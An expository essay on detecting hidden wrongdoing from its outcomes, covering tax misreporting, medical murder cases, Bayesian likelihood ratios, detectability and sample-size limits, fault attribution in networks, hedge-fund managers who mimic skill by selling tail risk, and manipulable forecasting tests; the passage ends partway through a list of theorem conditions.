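# Detecting wrongdoing when its outcomes look like accident or success

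## A hidden choice and a visible outcome

Detecting wrongdoing from its results means working out how someone chose to behave from what happened afterwards, without having seen the choice. This problem comes up in criminal trials, hospital inquiries and audits, and tax provides a simple example. A taxpayer leaves some income out of an annual return. The tax authority finds the income, and the taxpayer swears that leaving it out was an oversight. That may be true, but the return would look the same if the taxpayer had concealed the income, so the authority knows that income is missing but not why.

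*An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) used this taxpayer to introduce a game between society and a citizen who may offend by accident. The same structure appears in many other settings, so a few general terms help. The *agent* is the person, organisation or machine whose conduct is in question, here the taxpayer. The *monitor* is whoever tries to learn how the agent behaved, here the tax authority. The *hidden act* is the agent's choice, here whether to report everything or conceal something, which the monitor cannot see directly and has to infer from its effects. A *signal* is anything the monitor sees that may depend on the hidden act, such as the missing payment, a bank statement, or the fact that a return looks normal. The *accident rate* is how often agents who behave well still get bad outcomes. If 4 in every 100 honest taxpayers forget something, the accident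 rate is 4%.

### Three situations

How hard the monitor's job is depends on what bad conduct leaves behind.

Wrongdoing sometimes leaves a trace that good conduct almost never produces. A taxpayer who keeps one set of accounts for the authority and another for private use has left one. So did Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) recounts that other doctors had noticed an unusual number of deaths among Shipman's patients, but a first police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to bring charges. The police then learned of suspicious changes to former patients' wills, which now left assets to Shipman. They also found that he had given lethal doses of sedatives to healthy patients and afterwards altered their medical records to make them look ill. Innocent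 doctors often have patients die but hardly ever falsify their records afterwards, so the changes Shipman made to pass the murders off as natural deaths became some of the best evidence against him.

In other cases deliberate harm produces the same outcome as an accident. Examples include the omitted payment and, from Rubinstein, a parking permit with yesterday's date on it, a car with one headlight out, and a shopper leaving a supermarket with unpaid goods. The monitor can see that something has gone wrong but not whether the agent meant it. The difference matters because US law reserves the crime of tax evasion for wilful attempts. Yet according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not have the data to separate wilful misreporting from honest mistakes. In Britain, by contrast, HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated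 at 6.4%* (2026), a release from the tax authority, attributes 35% of unpaid tax to a failure to take reasonable care, 16% to error and 12% to evasion. These are shares of the money, so they give little indication of how many people cheat. They are also uncertain. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025), which covers the year before, labels the breakdown illustrative and explains that it rests partly on assumptions and expert judgement.

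Mistakes that usually cost the taxpayer money give some evidence of how common accidents are, but not a safe estimate. GAO analysed audits of a random sample of returns for 2014 and 2015 and looked at sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business alone. About 28% had reported their business income correctly, about 65% had reported too little, by $13,500 on average, and 7.5% had reported too much, by about $3,500. Overstating income generally means paying too much tax, so the over-reports suggest that honest error is fairly common. But honest errors may well lean towards under-reporting, as cheating does. *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* (Hemel, Holtzblatt and Rosenthal, 2022) mentions the taxpayer who forgets a one-off payment for a few hours of work, and forgetting income always errs in the taxpayer's favour. It is therefore not safe to assume that only as many people under-reported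 by mistake as over-reported, and that the remaining under-reporters cheated.

Bad conduct can also produce the same outcome as good conduct. If a plumber leaves some cash jobs off a tax return and no customer reports them, the return looks just like one from an honest plumber with less work. The monitor does not even have an omission to ask about. The opportunity to hide income seems to matter a lot. According to IRS estimates that GAO reviewed, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when employers or other third parties send the IRS substantial information about it, and about 55% when they send little or none.

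Which of these situations the monitor is in depends as much on the available signals as on the act, so it can change while the plumber's conduct stays the same. Suppose a bank sends the authority a record of the plumber's deposits. The authority can now see that the plumber left out the cash, but the omission might be an accident. If the authority then obtains a message in which the plumber tells an accountant to leave the cash out, it has evidence that distinguishes the omission from an accident.

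### Weighing a signal

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should change the monitor's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities. A 5% probability of dishonesty means 5 chances of dishonesty for every 95 of honesty, or odds of 1 to 19. With D for dishonest, H for honest and E for the signal, the rule is

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

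The term on the left is the posterior odds, the odds of dishonesty after the monitor has seen the signal. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the monitor saw it. The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the signal is under bad conduct than under good conduct.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 taxpayers (5%) are dishonest and the other 9,500 are honest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Suppose also that an investigation would find a particular trace, such as a second set of accounts, for 50% of the dishonest taxpayers and 0.1% of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 0.1, or 500, so finding the trace raises the odds of dishonesty from 1:19 to 500:19, a probability of about 96%. Counting the taxpayers gives the same answer, since investigators would find the trace for 250 dishonest taxpayers and only 9 or 10 honest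 ones.

Now suppose the monitor's only evidence is an omission, which 20% of dishonest taxpayers make and 4% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 5, so the odds of dishonesty are 5 to 19 and the probability is about 21%. Of 480 taxpayers with omissions, 100 are dishonest. The omission roughly quadruples the probability of dishonesty, but a taxpayer who pleads forgetfulness is still probably telling the truth.

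If the outcome is equally likely under both kinds of conduct, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%, however striking the outcome is. For example, something that happens to one in a million honest taxpayers and one in a million dishonest ones is not evidence of dishonesty.

The absence of a sign of dishonesty is evidence of honesty, though often weak evidence. In this example, 80% of dishonest people and 96% of honest people file a return with no visible omission, so a clean return lowers the probability of dishonesty only from 5% to about 4.2%. Searching for the second set of accounts and not finding it lowers the probability more, to about 2.6%.

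People often get this reasoning backwards. They take an accident rate of 4% to mean that a taxpayer with an omission has a 4% chance of being innocent, when in the example 79% of such taxpayers are innocent. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and Green and colleagues illustrate it with a medical test that comes out positive for 90% of people with a disease and 1% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 90. If only 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, the odds against having it start at 999 to 1, and a positive result still leaves them at about 11 to 1. Doctors who murder their patients are far rarer. Green and colleagues put the prior odds at around one in millions, and they point out that even if a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable under murder than under chance, chance may still be the better explanation. In Shipman's case, further evidence changed the odds.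 A monitor who receives a second signal takes the odds left by the first and multiplies them by the second signal's likelihood ratio, taking care not to count the same information twice.

The two terms on the right of the formula can come from different people. The Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019), a guide for barristers, gives the example of a defendant who is accused of kicking a man on the ground and claims to have stumbled over him. A forensic expert can provide a likelihood ratio by testifying that the blood on the defendant's shoes and trousers is far more likely if the defendant kicked the man than if the defendant stumbled. The expert cannot testify how likely it is that the defendant kicked him, because that depends on all the other evidence, which the expert may not know or may have seen in a biased way.

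### False alarms and missed cases

The monitor eventually has to turn a probability into a decision, which can be wrong in two ways. It can judge an agent guilty who behaved well (a *false alarm*) or judge an agent innocent who behaved badly (a *missed case*). Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, was the victim of a false alarm. A court convicted her in 2003 of murdering patients after hearing that the chance of so many deaths during one nurse's shifts was 1 in 342 million. Green and colleagues report that statisticians later argued the chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. She was acquitted at a retrial in 2010.

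A monitor can avoid false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but it then misses more of the guilty. The table shows this trade-off when the tax authority ignores small omissions and suspects only larger ones. The last row uses the distinctive trace instead.

| What makes the authority suspect a taxpayer | Share of the dishonest caught | Share of the honest accused | Missed cases (of 500) | False alarms (of 9,500) |
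|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any omission | 20% | 4% | 400 | 380 |
| An omission above £1,000 | 12% | 1% | 440 | 95 |
| An omission above £10,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 475 | 19 |
| A second set of accounts | 50% | 0.1% | 250 | about 10 |

Raising the threshold for omissions cuts false alarms from 380 to 19 but lets 75 more dishonest taxpayers through. No change to the threshold reduces both false alarms and missed cases, but the better signal produces fewer of each than any of the omission rules. The monitor can also improve a signal by lowering the accident rate. If reminders cut honest omissions from 4% to 1% while the dishonest carried on as before, suspecting any omission would produce 95 false alarms instead of 380, with no more missed cases. The chance that a taxpayer with an omission was dishonest would rise to 51%.

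The number of errors also depends on how common dishonesty is. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that how often a diagnostic test errs in each direction depends on its accuracy, its threshold, and the base rate of what it is meant to detect. If 50 of the 10,000 taxpayers were dishonest instead of 500, the authority that suspected any omission would accuse about 40 honest people for each cheat it caught.

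Where to put the threshold depends partly on values. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. Benjamin Franklin said a hundred, and *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* notes proposals from one to a thousand. One way to read these numbers is as how many missed cases are as bad as one false alarm. If the number is ten, the monitor should accuse only when the odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The second set of accounts passes that test at 96%, but even the omission above £10,000, at 57%, does not. Franklin's hundred would require 99%, and neither would pass.

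Economists who study deterrence have a reason to weigh the two errors more evenly. *Better that ten guilty persons escape* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2011) explains that in the standard model, acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent weaken deterrence equally, because the first makes crime more rewarding and the second makes honesty less rewarding. The paper instead attributes the high standard of proof in criminal courts to the cost of punishment itself.

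All of this assumes that the monitor knows the error rates, which are hard to find out because nobody can count missed cases directly. The IRS estimates how much misreporting its auditors overlook by comparing them with one another and scaling up their results to what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. GAO reports that this raised the estimate of tax lost to individual under-reporting in 2014–2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. Both figures include honest errors as well as dishonest ones. The method cannot pick up anything that every examiner misses. It can also magnify mistakes by examiners who find too much, and there are signs that some do. Hemel and colleagues cite figures showing that only 63% of the extra tax that examiners recommended in fiscal years 2015 to 2019 survived to a final assessment.

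If a monitor's only signal is equally likely under good and bad conduct, any rule for accusing people based on that signal will accuse the same share of the honest as of the dishonest. The monitor would do as well by accusing people at random, and better knowledge of the error rates would not help.

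## When wrongdoing can be detected at all

In economics, a *monitoring technology* describes what a monitor can observe. It gives the probability $P(s\mid a)$ of each signal $s$ for each act $a$ the agent might choose, and it need not include any equipment. For a tax authority that looks only for omissions, the technology consists of four probabilities. An honest taxpayer's return has a visible omission 4% of the time and none 96% of the time, while a dishonest taxpayer's return has one 20% of the time and none 80% of the time.

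When several people are at work, the probabilities can depend on what all of them do. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, imagines a worker called Friday and a supervisor called Robinson, who can either watch Friday or rest. Friday can work, shirk openly, or play solitaire, which looks like work to anyone watching. The monitoring technology gives the chance that Robinson receives good news about Friday's effort:

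| | Friday works | Friday shirks | Friday plays solitaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson watches | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Robinson rests | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rahman calls a deviation *undetectable* if it leaves the probability of every signal unchanged whatever the other participants do. It is *detectable* if it changes any of these probabilities for at least one combination of the others' actions. Solitaire is therefore an undetectable deviation from working. Shirking is detectable, although it doesn't affect the signals on days when Robinson rests.

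The condition about the other participants matters because an agent may be able to imitate good conduct in one situation but not in all of them. In another of Rahman's examples, adapted here, Bob has a task whose results depend on a choice by a colleague, Ann. Done properly, the task gives a good result half the time after one of Ann's choices and a third of the time after the other. Bob also has two shortcuts, one that always gives a good result and one that never does. He can match the results of proper work after Ann's first choice by tossing a fair coin to pick a shortcut, and after her second by using the always-good shortcut one time in three. No single mixture matches both, so if Bob cannot tell what Ann chose, a monitor who knows her choices can detect the shortcuts by looking at the two sets of results separately.

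### What payments can deter

Rewards and penalties tied to signals can deter only detectable deviations. Suppose Friday's pay is $w(s)$ when the signal is $s$. The expected pay from act $a$ is

$$\sum_s w(s)\,P(s\mid a)$$

If each signal is as likely under solitaire as under work, every term in this sum is the same for both, however the employer sets $w$. The idler gets a bonus for good news and a fine for bad news as often as the worker does, so neither offsets whatever Friday's idling is worth.

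Rahman proves that payments can deter any detectable deviation if they can be as large as necessary and the other participants at least sometimes do whatever exposes the deviation. A detectable deviation makes some signals more likely and others less likely, so a big enough difference in pay between those signals will outweigh what the agent gains by deviating. The payments can get very large. For example, if Robinson watches on only 1 day in 100, Friday's bonus for good news on that day has to be at least 100 times the cost of a day's effort.

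No such bonus works when solitaire is available. Friday will shirk if Robinson never watches, and can play solitaire if Robinson does. Robinson can still remove the temptation, for instance by taking the game off Friday's computer, or can change the method of monitoring by inspecting the finished work.

### Measuring the difference

Most bad conduct changes the probabilities at least a little. *Total variation distance* measures how much. If $P$ gives the probabilities under good conduct and $Q$ those under bad conduct, it is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

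$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_s |P(s)-Q(s)|$$

For the tax authority, the rate of omissions differs by 16 percentage points (4% against 20%), and so does the rate of clean returns (96% against 80%). The distance is half the total of 32, or 16 points. A distance of zero means the probabilities are identical, and a distance of 100 points means good and bad conduct never produce the same signal.

The distance is also the largest difference that any test can achieve, on one observation, between its detection rate (the share of badly behaved agents it accuses) and its false-alarm rate. A test is a list of signals that lead to an accusation. Adding a signal $s$ to the list raises the detection rate by $Q(s)$ and the false-alarm rate by $P(s)$, so it changes the difference by $Q(s)-P(s)$. The difference is therefore largest when the list contains only the signals that increase it, which are those with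 a likelihood ratio above 1. Since the probabilities under each kind of conduct add up to 100%, the increases from these signals equal the decreases that the other signals would cause. The increases therefore add up to half the sum of the absolute differences $|Q(s)-P(s)|$ over all signals, which is the total variation distance.

Suspecting every omission achieves the full 16 points, while suspecting only omissions above £1,000 scores 11 and only those above £10,000 scores 4.8. The authority might still prefer a higher threshold because it produces fewer false alarms, but no rule based on the same signal can score more than 16. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) give an equivalent form of the limit, in which the false-alarm rate and the missed-case rate must add up to at least 1 minus the distance. Here that minimum is 84%,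 which the authority reaches by suspecting every omission, with 4% false alarms and 80% missed cases.

### How many observations it takes

A monitor can detect wrongdoing better when it sees many results from the same agent. Suppose that a job goes wrong 5% of the time when the agent behaves well and more often when it behaves badly, and that results are independent. The monitor counts failures and accuses the agent if there are too many. It accepts falsely accusing 5% of good agents and aims to detect 80% of bad ones.

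NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the normal approximation to the binomial distribution for problems of this kind. If the monitor is looking only for an increase in failures, the approximation gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the failure rate under good conduct and $p_1$ the rate under bad conduct. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the 80% target for detection.

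If bad conduct raises the failure rate to 20%, the formula gives about 22 observations. This is slightly too low because failures come in whole numbers. With 22 observations, accusing at three or more failures gives 9.5% false alarms, and accusing at four or more catches only 67% of bad agents. An exact calculation shows that 27 observations are enough, because accusing at four or more failures then gives 4.4% false alarms and catches 82% of bad agents.

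If bad conduct raises the failure rate only from 5% to 6%, the monitor needs to observe about 3,100 jobs. In 3,118 jobs, a good agent has about 156 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 12, and a bad agent has about 187, with a standard deviation of about 13. A threshold of 176 failures would falsely flag about 5% of good agents and catch about 80% of bad ones. With fewer jobs, the two ranges overlap too much for any threshold to achieve both rates.

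If good and bad conduct both fail 5% of the time, no sample is large enough to tell them apart. Every possible record, whatever its length, has the same probability under both, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of records is zero. A test that falsely flags 5% of good agents will also flag 5% of bad agents, whether it uses 20 results or 20 million.

To disguise wrongdoing as accident, an agent must match the whole pattern of real accidents, not just their average rate. If accidents normally happen on 5% of jobs, an agent who fakes one on exactly every twentieth job matches that rate, but real accidents do not come at such regular intervals, so the pattern reveals the faking.

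### Is perfect imitation too rare to matter?

A sceptic could reply that nobody imitates good conduct that well, or that doing so would not be worth the effort. Rahman gives this some mathematical support by showing that if the participants have enough different actions and signals between them, every departure from required conduct is detectable under almost all monitoring technologies. Wrongdoing and good conduct would then produce identical probabilities only by coincidence, and a small change in the numbers would make them differ.

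But agents do not choose their deviations at random. Friday picks solitaire because it looks like work. Imitating honest behavior can also require nothing extra, as with the plumber's unreported cash jobs.

The sceptic's argument is weaker still because imitation does not have to be perfect. The table below keeps the good agent's failure rate at 5% and moves the bad agent's rate closer to it. The last column uses another of Rahman's results, for capped payments. If the employer can pay or fine at most $z$, it can deter a deviation only when the agent's gain is at most $z$ times the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or $2z$ times the total variation distance. The table sets $z$ at £1,000 per job.

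| Failure rate under bad conduct | Total variation distance | Observations needed | Largest gain per job that payments can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 points | about 22 | £300 |
| 10% | 5 points | about 150 | £100 |
| 6% | 1 point | about 3,100 | £20 |
| 5.1% | 0.1 points | about 296,000 | £2 |
| 5% | 0 | no number is enough | £0 |

If the employer pays £1,000 for each success and takes £1,000 for each failure, turning a success into a failure costs the agent £2,000. An agent who does that once in 100 jobs loses £20 per job on average, so the agent still gains from cheating that saves £30 per job. When the difference in failure rates falls to a tenth of its size, the expected penalty also falls to a tenth, but the number of jobs needed to detect the cheating rises about a hundredfold. Few monitors will see 296,000 jobs by one agent, and the agent may have done a lot of harm by then.

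A small difference is much easier to find if good conduct never produces the signal in question. Suppose bad conduct leaves a forged receipt in 1% of jobs and good conduct never does. The total variation distance is 1 point, as it is for failure rates of 5% and 6%. But 161 jobs are now enough for an 80% chance of finding a forgery, with no false alarms at all. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, discuss this type of case, a rate of zero against a rate of $\varepsilon$, where the number of observations grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. In general a better guide than total variation distance to the sample a monitor needs is the Hellinger divergence,

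$$\sum_s\left(\sqrt{P(s)}-\sqrt{Q(s)}\right)^2$$

The number of observations is roughly inversely proportional to this quantity, which is about 0.01 for the forged receipts and 0.0005 for the two failure rates. The ratio of these values is about 20, close to the ratio of 3,118 to 161.

These calculations assume that the monitor knows the accident rate exactly and has a complete record. Vallinayagam and colleagues study what happens when the data are incomplete or corrupt. Suppose that up to 1 record in 100 may be missing, and not at random. If a bad agent has 6 failures in 100 jobs and the record of one failure is missing, the remaining records show 5 failures in 99. A good agent with 5 failures in 100 jobs has the same result if the record of one success is missing. More data of the same quality will not distinguish the two agents. In their analysis, this happens whenever the total variation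 distance is no larger than the share of records that may be missing. Vallinayagam and colleagues also prove that if this share is guessed slightly too low, then for some pairs of distributions the standard test for corrupt data gets worse as results accumulate, until its two error rates add up to 100% and it is no better than guessing.

So the sceptic is right about conduct that leaves a trace honest people never leave. But when wrongdoing only makes ordinary accidents slightly more common, the accident rate is usually close enough to the honest rate to protect the agent from detection.

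### When an extra signal helps

A monitor in that position can look for another signal. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which ones are worth having. In the model, an employer sees an outcome $x$ but not the effort $a$ that a worker put in. Holmstrom asks when a contract that also uses a second signal $y$ can make both of them better off than the best contract based on $x$ alone. Under some technical assumptions, the answer is that it can do so if and only if $y$ is informative about the effort given that the employer already knows $x$. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability splits into two factors,

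$$f(x,y;a)=g(x,y)\,h(x;a)$$

with the effort appearing only in the factor that leaves out $y$. In the likelihood ratio for bad against good conduct, $g$ then appears on the top and the bottom and cancels, so $y$ has no effect on it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the principle in these terms: a signal has positive value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio.

Holmstrom's example is a repairer who maintains a machine that can also break down because of a part outside the repairer's control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the maintained part fails in 5% of months with good maintenance and 20% with bad, and the other part fails in 10% of months regardless. The machine then breaks down in 14.5% of months under good maintenance and 28% under bad, so an employer who knows only that it broke down has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If the employer can tell that the maintained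 part failed, the ratio is 4. Finding out which part failed cuts the number of months the employer needs to tell good maintenance from bad, with the same error rates as before, from about 51 to about 22. A second report that only repeated that the machine had broken down would not reduce that number.

A signal can be informative even if the agent has no influence over it. The weather is the same for lazy and hard-working farmers, so it can't show on its own which kind a farmer is. But a ruined crop suggests neglect if the weather was good, and is no evidence of neglect if a flood destroyed every field in the district. Holmstrom uses such a disaster to explain why farm workers should not bear the blame for every lost harvest.

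The principle does not establish how much a signal is worth. Holmstrom assumes that the employer can obtain and use the signal for free, and concedes that its value may occasionally be negligible. An employer can save money by investigating only after a bad outcome, which Holmstrom notes is common and still informative. But an employer who does this will never investigate bad conduct that produces good outcomes.

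### Knowing that something is wrong, and knowing who did it

Detecting wrongdoing differs from *attribution*, which means establishing who caused an outcome and whether they meant to. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) shows how the two differ in a computer network. In its model, each machine is supposed to follow an algorithm and signs its messages so that no other machine can forge them. A fault is any departure from the algorithm, and the other machines must determine from the messages whether one has occurred and which machine committed it.

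In one of their examples, machines F and H should each send a number from 1 to 10 to machine D, which should add them up and send the total to machine K. K receives 23. Something must be wrong, because two numbers of at most 10 cannot add up to 23. K can narrow the fault down to F, H and D, but no further. F or H may have sent too large a number, D may have added incorrectly, or more than one of them may be at fault.

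Haeberlen and Kuznetsov sort all faults into four classes:

- A *non-observable* fault leaves the correct machines with evidence that fits a network in which every machine is working properly. If F should have sent a 3, based on an input that only F can see, and sends a 7 instead, the total looks perfectly normal.
- An *ambiguous* fault shows that some machine is faulty but not that the culprit is among the suspects. K's 23 is ambiguous if the only suspect is D.
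- An *omission* fault occurs when a machine fails to send a message that it owed.
- A *commission* fault occurs when a machine sends a combination of messages that no correct machine would ever send.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov show that only omission and commission faults are detectable, where detection includes narrowing the fault down to the suspects. The proof that non-observable faults are undetectable resembles the argument about equal probabilities. For any such fault, they construct one run of the network in which every machine is correct and another in which the fault occurs, and the correct machines receive the same messages in both. A detector would have to accuse a machine in the second run and clear it in the first on the same information. For ambiguous faults, the two runs differ in which machines are faulty.

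As with Friday's solitaire, the solution is a different monitoring technology. If the rules required D to forward the signed messages from F and H along with the total, K could check them. A signed 16 from H would expose H, and a signed 5 and 7 would expose D. If D did not forward them, that would be an omission, which is harder to deal with than a commission because a missing message may only be late, whereas a signed message that should not exist is proof by itself. In a network where up to 10 machines may be faulty, detecting commissions can require 12 messages for every message the original algorithm sends, and detecting omissions can require 34. All this assumes that the only evidence is the messages sent and received. An engineer who could open F and inspect its input might catch the fault that the other machines cannot detect.

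An employer can sometimes deter wrongdoing without knowing who did it. If the employer sees only a team's total output, fining every member when output falls gives each of them a reason to work, though it also punishes the innocent. The method needs an outsider to keep the fines. If payments within the team must always add up to the same amount, one member's fine goes to another member, who could be the culprit. Rahman cites joint work with Ichiro Obara which proves that incentives under this restriction require the employer to identify someone who behaved well, as well as to detect that someone did not.

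Identifying the right machine does not establish intent. Either a bug in H's software or an attacker who controls H can make it send a 16, and H's signature on the message is the same in both cases.

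## Imitating success

Friday can get away with playing solitaire because it looks like work to Robinson. In the same way, an agent who lacks a skill can sometimes produce the record of someone who has it. Such an agent is a *mimic*. Fund managers are a good first example because the chance that a mimic among them succeeds is easy to calculate.

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) analysed hedge funds, which are largely unregulated investment funds. The manager typically takes 1% to 2% of the fund each year, plus a bonus that is most often 20% of any return above a benchmark. Many funds give their investors audited gains and losses but no details of the fund's holdings. Those investors can judge the manager only by the returns, because they can't see how the manager earned them.

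### Selling insurance and calling it skill

Suppose a manager with no skill runs a $100 million fund. The money could sit in government bonds, and the manager wants to beat the bonds by 4% this year. The method has four steps, described here without counting the bonds' interest.

1. The manager picks an unlikely event, such as a sharp fall in share prices on a particular day, and offers contracts that each pay the buyer $1 if it happens. These contracts are a type of option, and they work like insurance. The manager chooses an event for which buyers will pay about 3.85 cents per contract.
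2. The manager sells 104 million contracts for a total of $4 million. The fund now has $104 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the event does not happen, the contracts expire and the fund reports a return 4% above bonds. The chance of this is at least 1/1.04, or about 96%.
4. If the event does happen, the buyers take the whole $104 million and the fund is finished.

A 96.15% chance of $104 million is worth $100 million on average, so the manager has added no value. Investors have taken on about a 1 in 26 risk of losing everything, and the premiums they received for it look like the result of skill in the accounts.

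To multiply the fund by any other number $x$, the manager picks an event that costs $1-1/x$ per dollar to insure against. The fund then survives with a probability of at least $1/x$, because the price of insuring a dollar against a market fall is at least the probability of the fall. This holds in the standard pricing model that Foster and Young use, provided that shares grow faster than bonds on average.

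Repeating the trick each year gives their theorem. If the target is to beat the benchmark by factors $x_1, x_2,\dots,x_T$, none of them below 1, a manager with no skill can match the whole series with probability

$$P(\text{match})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{x_1}\times\frac{1}{x_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{x_T}$$

For 4% a year over ten years this is $1/1.04^{10}$, or about 68%.

| Yearly return above the benchmark | Chance of lasting 10 years (at least) | Chance of lasting 20 years (at least) |
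|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 4% | 68% | 46% |
| 10% | 39% | 15% |

The mimic only needs to know what these returns are, not how a skilled manager earns them. The mimic can gamble on a single day each year and keep the money in bonds the rest of the time.

Ten good years are therefore weak evidence of skill. Suppose that skilled managers beat the benchmark by 4% every year, but nine in ten managers are mimics. A perfect ten-year record raises the probability that a manager is skilled only from 10% to about 14%. A crash would show that the manager was a mimic, but only after the investors had lost their money.

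Foster and Young credit the economist Andrew Lo with the first specific example, in 2001. Lo used data from the 1990s to simulate the results of an imaginary manager who sold options that paid out if the S&P 500 share index fell by more than about 7% within one to three months. Agarwal and Naik later found that the returns of many share-focused hedge funds resemble those from selling such options. As Foster and Young point out, this does not prove that the managers are doing it deliberately. Some may sincerely believe that they can outsmart the market, and their investors face much the same losses either way.

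### Why changing the fees does not help

Imitating a skilled fund manager can pay very well. Foster and Young compare two managers who each start with $100 million and charge 2% a year plus a 20% bonus, when bonds pay 5%. A skilled manager who beats bonds by 10% every year earns over $80 million in fees in ten years. A mimic who aims for the same returns can expect over $40 million. Until it crashes, the mimic's fund also attracts new investors as fast as the skilled manager's, because their records are identical.

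One common reform is a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its highest previous value. This does not affect the mimic, whose fund rises every year until it collapses.

Another is to delay the bonus until the end of the ten years. In the same example, the mimic's fund has about a 39% chance of lasting that long, and the bonus is then $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected payment, but a manager receives it only if the fund survives. Allowing for the chance of a crash, the mimic's expected bonus is about $17 million, on top of the yearly fees. A clawback, which makes managers repay earlier bonuses after a loss, has a similar weakness. It takes back at most what the manager has received, so a mimic may get rich and at worst ends up with nothing.

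Real penalties look more promising. Suppose the manager has to put down a deposit $D$, which investors keep if the fund crashes. If the fund reaches its target, multiplying the investors' money by $X$, the manager gets the deposit back and a fee $F$. A skilled manager could turn the same deposit into $DX$ by investing it privately, and so will sign only if

$$F>D(X-1)$$

The mimic wins $F$ with probability $1/X$ and loses $D$ otherwise, and so will sign if

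$$\frac{F}{X}>D\left(1-\frac{1}{X}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by $X$ gives the skilled manager's condition again. For ten years at 4%, $X$ is about 1.48, so with a deposit of $100 both managers want a fee of more than $48. Any deposit large enough to keep the mimic out also keeps the skilled manager out, because better investors give up more return when their money is tied up in a deposit.

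This argument assumes that the mimic cares only about average earnings. Foster and Young accept that someone who dislikes risk, or wants a lasting reputation, might not take the gamble, but they note that a cautious mimic can spread the risk by starting several funds, apparently under separate management, that bet on unrelated events. Making managers keep some of their own money in the fund does not deter a mimic, because that money earns the benchmark return on average and the manager may be able to insure it through private trades.

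The published version of the paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone, and that delayed bonuses and clawbacks need to come with disclosure of managers' positions and strategies. An investor who sees that the fund has sold 104 million contracts can work out what a market fall would cost, even though the returns look the same as a skilled manager's. But a bare list of holdings may not be enough. Foster and Young say their simple version might not fool an auditor who discovered it, but a manager could easily disguise it, and Lo showed how to build the same gamble out of other trades, so investors need information about the fund's risks that they can verify.

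### Forecasters who know nothing

Experts who forecast probabilities raise a similar problem. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. The usual check is *calibration*, which requires that it rained on about 30% of the days when the forecaster said 30%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster gave.

Even honest forecasters can be calibrated without knowing much. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first tells people which days will be wet.

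*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a weak test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it without learning anything about rain, by keeping a running total of the forecasts minus the number of rainy days. If the total is below zero, the next forecast is 100%. If it is above zero, the next forecast is 0%, and if it is exactly zero, 50%. The total stays within half a day of zero whatever the weather, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the actual frequency.

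Calibration is harder to fake because it checks each forecast value separately. No fixed rule can guarantee it, because for any such rule it could rain on exactly the days when the rule gives less than a 50% chance, which would make the forecasts badly wrong. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can be almost certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. Because the choice is partly random, no run of weather can be set up in advance to contradict each day's forecast.

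A test is *manipulable* if someone with no relevant knowledge can pass it in this way, whatever happens. Tests that look stricter can be manipulable too. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes one in which the forecaster gives a probability for every possible history and passes if the actual history was more probable under those forecasts than under a benchmark. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible histories of wet and dry days, and the benchmark might give them all the same probability. An ignorant forecaster can pick one history at random, call it impossible, and divide its probability equally among the other 1,023, which makes each of them slightly more probable than it is under the benchmark. The forecaster fails only if the history they excluded is the one that occurs, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

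### The general result

Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a very broad class of tests is manipulable. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The test passes true experts. Whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who reports its true probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
- At any date, the verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along that observed history. It cannot depend on what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently, or will say later.
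- The forecaster knows the test. If the tester picks one of several tests at random, the forecaster knows the odds of each.
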